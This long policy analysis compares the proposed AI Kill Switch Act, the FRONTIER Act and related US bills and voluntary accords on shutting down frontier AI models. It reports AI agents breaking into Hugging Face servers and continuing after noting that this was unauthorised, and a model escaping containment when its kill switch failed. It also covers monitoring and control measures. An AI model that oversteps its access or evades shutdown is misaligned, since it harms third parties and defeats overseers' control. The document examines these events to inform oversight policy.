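The analogy fails because companies have more protection from these agencies than they would under the bill. The FDA must expect serious harm before it acts, whereas the bill's definition of a covered incident includes harmless ones. The FDA also has to give the company a chance to act first, and then hear its side. The other agencies Lieu mentions must follow similar safeguards. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has to hold a hearing before ordering a recall, and it goes to a federal court if a product poses an imminent hazard. The road safety agency must let a carmaker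 present its case before making a final decision that a car has a defect.

A mistaken shutdown could also cost customers more than a mistaken lettuce recall, since shoppers have other food to buy.

#### What a voluntary step would add

Sacks says Anthropic refused a request. According to CEPA, Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and that nobody genuinely sought its cooperation. Much of this argument over June might have been avoided if the company had been given a formal opportunity to act first. If the law had required a written request stating the problem and the deadline, there would be a document to settle the point.

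Some AI incidents will move too fast for the voluntary step. Agents that have reached another company's servers can do a lot of damage while lawyers discuss a deadline. The bill could allow the Secretary to skip this step when delay would probably cause serious harm, and to limit it to hours rather than days in other cases.

A hearing would not cause any such delay, because an AI company could argue its case while the model stayed off, just as the FDA holds its hearing after the company has had to stop distribution. The two-day limit is shorter than the five days the draft gives the Secretary to answer a petition. A hearing would be the easiest of food law's protections to copy.

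### The fear abroad

Foreign governments also worry about this power, and they cannot vote for or against the officials who hold it. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said one aim of her new proposals was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) traces this fear to American sanctions and export controls, which can oblige a US company to cut off a foreign customer regardless of their contract.

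Chavez gives an example from before the Anthropic order. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. Microsoft later corrected that testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to disconnect him or lose the service altogether.

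The June order affected every foreign customer at once. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). European finance ministers pressed for guaranteed access to Anthropic's systems, and Austria suggested hosting the company in Europe. The International Association of Privacy Professionals took a calmer view and described the episode as a failure of governance.

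#### Rubio's cable

On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats a cable with talking points against the idea of a US "kill switch", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Rubio told them to call the idea exaggerated, and the cable included the line "There is no government 'magic button.'" He also told them to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures that would restrict American technology companies, and to present American AI as the best available.

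The cable is right that the US government cannot shut down a model itself and needs the company to act. But the effect on a hospital in Lyon that loses its model is the same whether an Anthropic engineer or a federal employee turns it off. The cable also said that pausing "narrow uses" of a technology was not a kill switch, but it did not mention the June order, which was broad.

European politicians were not persuaded. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode showed that the United States had a real kill switch and was willing to use it. His colleague Aura Salla said American threats against Denmark and other countries had created mistrust that talking points could not remove. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, sympathised with the safety concerns behind the order but said the administration's use of tariffs and sanctions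 against friendly countries made Rubio's message hard to sell.

The timing was also awkward, because Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the day after Reuters reported on the cable. Politico mentioned the cable in its report on the bill's launch.

### Whether a law would calm that fear

A law could help because it would be harder to undo than a promise. Chavez describes the present arrangement as permanent power with temporary restraint. Congress has written sanctions and export controls into statute, but most assurances about how Washington will use them depend on the current administration. President Trump, for example, revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office. So foreign governments have reason to value limits that only Congress can remove.

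The bill's trigger should also be less frightening than the June order because it depends on what a model did rather than its users' nationality. A full shutdown would hurt American customers as well as foreign ones, so it would be a poor way to pressure an ally. Courts could also examine the Secretary's reasons.

But the bill limits only the new power it creates. The laws that foreign governments fear, on export controls and sanctions, would stay the same. An administration that wanted to pressure a country could ignore the Kill Switch Act and use the method of 12 June again. Officials could do the same even in a domestic dispute if they found the bill's conditions inconvenient.

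The bill would also confirm that every large American developer had a working way to cut off users. That would change little in practice, but symbolically it is the opposite of what the US government did with GPS. In 2000 the government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal, and in 2007 it committed to building new satellites without the ability to do so. Chavez cites this as a precedent for restraint, though a limited one. Allies could trust the commitment partly because the new satellites would be unable to degrade the signal. No comparable commitment is possible for a hosted model, so allies' trust would depend on the rules for using the switch.

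On balance, the draft would probably confirm the fear more than calm it. It does not mention allies, does not require notice to foreign governments before a shutdown, and leaves the older powers unchanged. Its name would add to the fear. Other decisions in Washington have not helped either. By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

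Two weeks before the bill's introduction, Chavez proposed rules that would limit the government more. The government could cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights. It would have to state which law it was using and normally give the partner notice and time to fix the problem. It would use a full cutoff only as a last resort, and even then AI systems behind essential public services such as health care would keep running. That last rule would need exceptions for a model that was out of control, because a hospital's copy might be as dangerous as any other. A tested backup would protect patients better than keeping such a model running.

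Congress could build on those ideas without weakening the emergency power. It could make the Kill Switch Act the only way to withdraw a hosted model from the whole market on safety grounds, while leaving sanctions and export controls available against named people, companies and countries. Anthropic and its customers in allied countries would then have had a defined procedure in June. Congress would also have to widen the bill's trigger, because the flaw in Fable 5 was not a covered incident. Otherwise the government could not act against a similar flaw, even if it turned out to be as grave as Sacks said.

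## Where the AI companies and the White House stand

Critics of the bill worry about what officials would do with the power to shut down a model. The Trump administration prefers to let AI companies regulate themselves, and the companies have said almost nothing about the bill. The administration and the companies have both talked more freely about stopping AI systems in general, which gives some idea of what they might accept.

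### Silence on the bill itself

The BBC asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment when Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July. Neither responded immediately, according to the BBC, and neither had commented publicly by the next day. No later statement for or against the bill from either company has attracted wide coverage, nor has any from Google, Meta, Microsoft or the industry's main trade associations.

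Lobbying reports can't be relied on to show where companies stand on the bill. Federal law requires lobbyists to list the issues they worked on, with bill numbers where practicable, but not which side they took. A company trying to defeat the bill could file the same entry as one trying to improve it.

Any explanation for this silence is a guess. OpenAI may have thought that opposing an off switch would look bad just after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had reason to be wary of a new shutdown power, having just had two models forced off the market. The companies did speak about regulation more generally. OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law after the breach, and by mid-September technology executives were asking Washington for rules and meeting "political intransigence", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). *Top AI companies call for safety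 measures* (Revell, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies raising alarms.

A company can call for regulation in general without supporting this bill. It might welcome outside testing of its models but still object to a cabinet secretary switching one off.

Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft but no longer runs it, is the best-known technology figure to reject the idea of a kill switch. He wants policymakers to require monitoring rather than shutdown mechanisms. He told NBC News that AI had not reached the stage where systems "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that the discussion showed "how nontechnical various people are" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

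Gates is partly right. OpenAI's agents did take over computers in July, including dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but the model directing them stayed on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could stop it. The company took far longer to notice the attack than to halt it, so he is right to emphasize monitoring. But monitoring can only alert people to a problem, and they still need to be able to act on the alert.

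### What the companies say about stopping a model

Anthropic's leaders have come closest to endorsing a government power. In June Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". He wanted more government policy on the ability to control AI development. Such policy could mean slowing the training of new models, which the Kill Switch Act would not do.

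Dario Amodei's essay that month was more specific. It proposed that the government be able to block a frontier model after an outside assessment, before anything had gone wrong. Under the bill, officials can issue an emergency order only after a covered incident, but they don't need an outside assessment. Amodei could therefore think the bill is too weak and also gives officials too little oversight, so his essay is not evidence that Anthropic supports it.

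Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct would require the company's own models to accept being shut down, according to a September report in THE Journal, an education technology magazine. A model would also have to fail a task rather than work around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and expected a revised version to guide its model development from 2027.

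A code like Microsoft's would complement the bill by addressing whether a model tries to get round the shutdown controls that the bill requires companies to have. Training a model to accept shutdown should make any switch more reliable, but a company would be unwise to rely on the model's good behaviour alone. The agents in the Hugging Face breach carried on with their attack after writing that it was unauthorised.

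Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called for something very close to the bill's technical requirement. In October, according to The Next Web, he argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. He compared an advanced model to a powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. But he was advising companies on how to manage their own systems, and the authorised person could be an employee, so his argument does not support shutdown orders from Homeland Security.

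In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down. Anthropic has focused more on whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on stopping systems automatically, according to Axios. When a monitor finds something suspicious, the system can flag it, delay risky actions and alert staff. OpenAI has gone further towards automatic shutdown with the stopping rules it adopted after the breach.

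These policies suggest that the largest developers would have little objection in principle to the duty to maintain a shutdown capability, since they already say they want most of what it requires. They would have more reason to fight over the emergency order, the incident reports and the fines.

### The administration before the accord

The White House's first step was to get early access to models. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate new systems before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the arrangement. The subjects of the reviews include cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

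President Trump extended this approach on 2 June with an executive order. It asked companies to volunteer their models for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Early access may reveal a danger, but it doesn't let anyone stop a model already in use. The BBC pointed out in July that no rule required the companies sharing their models to be able to shut them off.

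Ten days after signing an order that set up a voluntary review, the administration used export-control law to force a withdrawal by Anthropic. It prefers to let AI companies police themselves, but it is sometimes willing to compel them.

The White House's first response to the Hugging Face breach was muted. On the day Lieu introduced the bill, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The official's reported remarks were about the incident, not the bill. On 4 August the White House hosted AI companies to discuss the framework for the reviews that the June order had set in motion.

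The framework remained confidential, and on 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the administration's efforts but argued that the review process must be public and that officials should develop it transparently. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its side of a voluntary agreement if they don't know the terms.

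#### Trump on kill switches

Trump has spoken about stopping AI systems without addressing the details of the bill. In September remarks quoted by Axios, he was confident that people would always be able to stop a robot they disliked, with what he called "a little gear".

Trump treats the off switch as something that will exist anyway, while the bill's sponsors argue that nothing guarantees it will. His remark is compatible with requiring companies to build one, but it also suggests that he sees no need for a law.

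Trump's other comments that month were more hostile to the concerns behind the bill. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Two days later, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he considered himself enough of a guardrail against rogue AI and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy".

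A president can be a guardrail only if he has powers he can use. The export-control power that the Trump administration used in June restricts who may receive a technology. It is poorly suited to a model that has escaped its developer's control, because the problem then is the model's behavior rather than who is using it. The bill would give Trump's Secretary of Homeland Security a more suitable power, which is a reason the White House might come to like it.

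### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here covers AI in general. Later reports list SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Microsoft did not sign, although it had drafted the most explicit rule on accepting shutdown.

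The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) summarises in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It should also ensure that they do not hack into or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
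- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

None of the four layers requires a company to be able to shut a model down. Fixing a problem might sometimes involve stopping a model, and a careful auditor would probably ask whether the company could do it. But a company could have all four layers in place without ever testing an off switch. The omission is odd given the timing. Around the day of the signing, TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) linked to another TechSpot story, whose headline reported that OpenAI had paused training after a model escaped containment "and its kill switch failed".

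The accord is broader than the bill in one respect, because its controls apply during training and its language on hacking has no exemption for tests. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and the break-ins by Claude and Muse Spark, all of which the bill's testing exemption might exclude.

| | White House accord | Draft Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six that chose to sign | All that meet the cost and revenue tests |
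| Break-ins during tests | Within the promised controls | Possibly exempt |
| Shutdown capability | Not among the four layers | Required by rule |
| Outside check | An auditor, apparently of the company's choice | CISA can investigate |
| Who receives reports | A committee of the company's board | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Penalty | None | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for breaching the emergency provisions |

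Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it made industry self-regulation Washington's formal answer to the summer's safety failures. Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

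The text leaves room for Amodei's view, since it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. But if Congress did only that, it would make auditing compulsory without requiring an off switch or creating an emergency power.

#### Dates for the promises

The accord originally contained no deadlines. The White House task force responsible for it adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on dates for four central goals of the accord, which the news site Semafor described as "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

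Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, the companies also promised to have a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, and minimum internal controls by the end of January. Board reviews are also set for January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

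The minimum controls are the obvious place for a shutdown requirement. The companies and the task force could include one in January without waiting for Congress, and they could also require the drills that the bill leaves out. But the accord doesn't commit them to including a shutdown requirement.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Director and one other official before issuing an emergency order. If it became law while Clayton held the post, he would be helping to run a voluntary scheme with the same companies he might advise the Secretary to act against. Running the scheme could give him useful knowledge of the companies' systems, but it could also make him reluctant to admit that the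 scheme had failed.

### What became of the Seoul pledges

AI companies have made promises of this kind before. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes three outcomes the signatories were to achieve, the first of which was to identify and manage the risks of their frontier models. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the companies were to decide which risks were unacceptable and to refrain from developing models that could not stay within those limits.

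This last promise, which CNBC called a "kill switch" in a headline at the time, was to stop building a dangerous model. It did not require anyone to keep a way to shut down a finished one.

The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies had joined by then. In March 2025, METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published policies. The other eight included Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its breach.

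The pledges led most signatories, including the largest American developers, to publish frameworks, but those that didn't faced no consequences. The companies that published also kept control of the terms. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that, under certain conditions, it could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

The 2026 accord improves on Seoul by requiring an outside auditor. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", which Amodei had already proposed. Evaluators with that much access might have found the agents' messages in May. But TechSpot notes that companies need not publish what their evaluators find, so the public could still not hear about a bad report.

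### When a company declines

Speed is a good argument for voluntary commitments. OpenAI overhauled its monitoring within about six weeks of the end of the Hugging Face breach, while the bill would impose no duty on any company until Congress passed it and CISA wrote a rule. The accord took longer, since it had no dates for two months and the companies then had four weeks to find auditors.

Companies also know their own systems best. An official in Washington could not easily tell which internal checkpoints descend from a faulty model, and even OpenAI missed one. A company can change its controls as soon as it discovers a new kind of failure, while the bill provides for a yearly update. If Congress wrote the technical details into law, developers might have to keep controls that no longer suited their models.

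But expertise helps only if the people in charge listen to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. The accord's board committee is supposed to prevent this by giving internal teams someone other than executives to report to, but its members would still be directors of the company whose products they might have to delay.

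TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers who want a statute see the breach as evidence that safety planning cannot rest on developers' voluntary commitments alone. That is a fair conclusion about prevention, but OpenAI did shut down its internal model without an order. Still, a company has much more reason to stop a research model that is attacking other businesses and earning nothing than to withdraw a profitable product over a danger it considers exaggerated.

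The June dispute is the closest thing to a real case. Sacks and Anthropic disagree about whether the company refused a proper request, but persuasion did not settle the dispute, and officials turned to export-control law. The accord would not have changed that, because it has no procedure for resolving disagreements between a company and the government over whether a model is safe.

Suppose an auditor hired under the accord finds that a developer can switch off its public model but not the copies its researchers use. Repairs would delay a release by a month, and management decides to release on schedule without them. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which sides with management. Under the accord, the matter would end there unless someone told the press or the White House pressured the developer. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers,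 might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to prove that in a separate case. Under the Kill Switch Act, once CISA's rule was in force, the agency could demand the auditor's documents and the Secretary could fine the developer for every day the fault remained, provided the law covered its internal models.

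## Other bills in Congress and this bill's progress

The White House accord relies on auditors whose findings a company can overrule. A bill from a group of House members would make audits mandatory for the largest developers, so that outsiders examine their models before anyone has to shut one down. The bill also contains an emergency power that would conflict with the one in Lieu's bill.

### Checking models before they cause harm

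The main bill of this kind is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. In the previous Congress, Obernolte and Lieu led the House's bipartisan AI task force, which had 24 members, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Checking models early is attractive because a shutdown can't return stolen data and may come too late if the developer is slow to notice the damage. But a check tied to a model's release would not have covered the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap by covering models that developers use only internally.

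The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, and report serious incidents to the government.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the past three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, hire an outside auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department.
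- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess its safety work continuously and report at least every six months.

In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses "only on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That describes the bill's top tier, which has about five members according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. The bottom tier has no revenue test, so unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would include a company like Safe Superintelligence, a $32 billion start-up that sells nothing.

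The two bills set nearly the same threshold for which models they cover, so both could miss many of Anthropic's recent models. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA could correct this in its yearly update. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could only raise the threshold, and the Canary Institute wants Congress to let the department lower it instead.

#### What the auditors would decide

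The developer would still decide when to release a model, and no official would have to approve it first. The only check the bill requires before release is a risk assessment that the developer conducts and publishes itself.

The licensed assessors would judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the risk is acceptable if there is enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage and will probably produce $5 billion in benefits. The expected loss is $500 million, a tenth of the benefits, so the model could pass without further safeguards. The bill contains no formula for this comparison, so another assessor might give extra weight to disasters and fail the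 same model.

If an assessor recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The assessor then has a week to say whether that is enough, and the government receives both opinions. The bill does not clearly require the developer to make the changes. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For less serious findings, the main pressure on the developer would be publicity, because it must publish the assessment with sensitive parts removed.

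#### From the June draft to the bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released for comment on 4 June. The draft also covered subjects such as AI in schools and labour market data. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode too many state laws.

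Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues for such a bill even if its first version doesn't work well. He reasons that serious AI risks may require complex federal regulation within a few years, and that an agency can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. He therefore wants the government to start now, though he doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make the work a priority.

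Over seven weeks, the sponsors revised the draft to shorten the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, add the spending-based test, narrow the bill's effect on state law and create the emergency power. They also removed the draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could still report an incident to the Commerce Department confidentially, but the bill would not stop the company from firing that employee for doing so.

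### A second emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, would be enough.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A Secretary could therefore argue that this power applies as soon as a dangerous model exists, because the risk is already present, even if no disaster is likely for years.

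The two emergency powers would apply in different situations. The Secretary of Commerce could act on a danger found in testing, such as a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could not. If a model disabled part of its monitoring during ordinary use and threatened no catastrophe, only the Kill Switch Act would allow an order.

The FRONTIER Act gives companies several protections that Lieu's draft lacks. Before issuing even a provisional order, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most. A final order requires written reasons and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. Congress must receive a copy of every order within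 three days.

Companies would have worse access to the courts than under Lieu's draft, which would let them go to the D.C. Circuit on the day they received an order. Apart from constitutional claims, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had made it final. If the company asked for a hearing on the day the order arrived, the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the order could last another seven days. A model could therefore be off for 37 days without a judge reviewing the evidence.

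The FRONTIER Act also does not explicitly require companies to build an off switch, so the Secretary might order a suspension that a company could not fully carry out. The Commerce Department could perhaps close this gap by rule, because a large developer's safety plan must explain how it would respond to an incident.

#### If Congress passed both

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise this only if it expressly referred to that section, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security could therefore order a shutdown after a minor incident but might have no power in the gravest cases. A company that received an order in such a case could ask a court to block it. Congress could avoid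 this conflict by adding a cross-reference or giving the power to one department.

The same clause might not have prevented the June export-control order. Lutnick justified the order by citing the danger that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. Commerce could argue that this was a different ground from catastrophic risk, and Anthropic would have to persuade a judge that the two were substantially the same.

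Trahan has argued for giving responsibility to Commerce, where AI safety would be "out in the open where the public can see it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Her bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary. But putting Commerce in charge does not guarantee openness, since the department issued the June order in a private letter.

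Commerce would have fewer investigative powers than CISA. The Canary Institute points out that the FRONTIER Act includes no power to subpoena documents and no funding for the new under secretary who would run the scheme. The under secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer, but would depend mostly on what smaller developers chose to submit.

### Moran's seven-day reports

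Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 25 June as H.R. 9477. Once a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, the developer would have seven days to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would decide which developers and models the law covered.

Besides incidents, the bill would require a developer to report that a model could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, even if nobody had used it that way. The developer would also have to report a near miss in which only luck prevented harm. The flaw that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 might have qualified, although Anthropic would probably have argued that the risk was not serious enough.

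The 48-hour deadline mentioned in some descriptions of the bill applies to the government, not to companies. If a company's report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours to tell the leaders of both chambers and the heads of several committees. Companies would have to report the most urgent cases in less than seven days, with the Secretary setting the exact deadline. They would also have to send follow-up reports as they learn more, with a limit of 30 days.

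Moran's exemption for tests is much narrower than the one in the Kill Switch Act. A developer could leave a model's attempt to escape control unreported only if the sole cause was a test designed to produce that behaviour, the model was not in public use, and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would do something similar once in public use. ExploitGym was designed to make agents attack software, not to make them break into another company, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

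The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report too, if OpenAI's internal model had used enough computing power. It counts "loss of control" as a serious incident, with no exemption for testing, but does not define the phrase. Developers have 72 hours to report, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, 27 July under Moran's bill and 4 August under the Kill Switch Act. A regulator could have argued that the reporting periods under the first two bills started in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet.

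#### How the two deadlines would fit together

Moran has backed two bills with different reporting deadlines. A company could have to report the same event to Commerce within seven days under one and to Homeland Security within 15 days under the other. The bills don't conflict, and a shared form would reduce the duplicate work. Commerce could also forward the first report, which would give Homeland Security time to consider an emergency order before the second arrived.

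Moran's bill would let agencies use the company's first report to deal with a danger, but not to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except for breaking the reporting law itself. Homeland Security could therefore use the report to order a shutdown, but not to fine the company for missing the 15-day deadline.

This protection should make companies more willing to admit mistakes. The Canary Institute recommends a similar approach modeled on aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss usually avoid punishment. Airlines now have about one fatal accident per 100 million flights. The institute attributes part of that record to this reporting system and to a separate agency that can compel evidence after a crash.

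### A switch that only companies control

*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a bill in September that would require an AI kill switch but leave companies in control of it. Kennedy's bill keeps the part of Lieu's bill that conservatives find easiest to accept and omits the emergency order that worries them.

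Kennedy's bill would be enough if companies were always willing to use the switch, as OpenAI was in July. But it would not settle a dispute like the one in June, so the government would have to rely on export controls or another law written for a different purpose.

Kennedy planned to ask the Senate on 16 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. He told Semafor that he wasn't sure whether anyone would object. By early December, Congress had not enacted any shutdown requirement.

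Other senators have proposed different measures. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to ban artificial superintelligence outright, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*.

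The table compares the three House bills.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies earning $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Developers that Commerce designates |
| What a company must report | Covered incidents outside testing | Loss of control, deception, access to weights, catastrophic harm | Dangerous behaviour and abilities, theft of weights, near misses |
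| Company's deadline | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Seven days, less in urgent cases |
| What allows a shutdown order | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | No such power |
| Who acts | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, who receives the reports |
| Highest daily penalty | $2 million, or $20 million under the emergency provisions | $1 million, or $10 million for defying an order; prison for wilful violations | $2 million |
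| Effect on state law | Overrides public-records laws | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Overrides public-records laws and limits how states use reports |

### The dispute over state laws

California came close to requiring that AI developers be able to shut down their largest models two years before Lieu's bill. SB 1047, a state bill by Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a very large model before they started training it. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at cloud prices, which is a precedent for Lieu's cost test. It limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, explicitly addressing the problem of published weights.

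Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the Kill Switch Act.

California then passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to maintain an off switch. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same transparency rules, and Illinois added outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans.

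Bullock thinks these laws are a useful start but too weak on their own. He cites xAI, which complies with the California law by publishing a plan that describes its practices only in general terms. In Illinois, the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. He thinks a federal agency would be better able to set standards for the plans and license the auditors.

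#### A floor or a ceiling

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them do so. AI companies generally prefer one national standard to many different state laws. Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has been much slower to act.

The Great American AI Act would have blocked for three years state laws regulating AI development, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress* (2026). Bullock warned that this could also affect laws protecting children, if complying with them required companies to change how they trained their models. Some Republicans also objected. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

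The FRONTIER Act is narrower but has no time limit. It prohibits states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause is also aimed at existing laws. It stops states from enforcing such obligations, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets.

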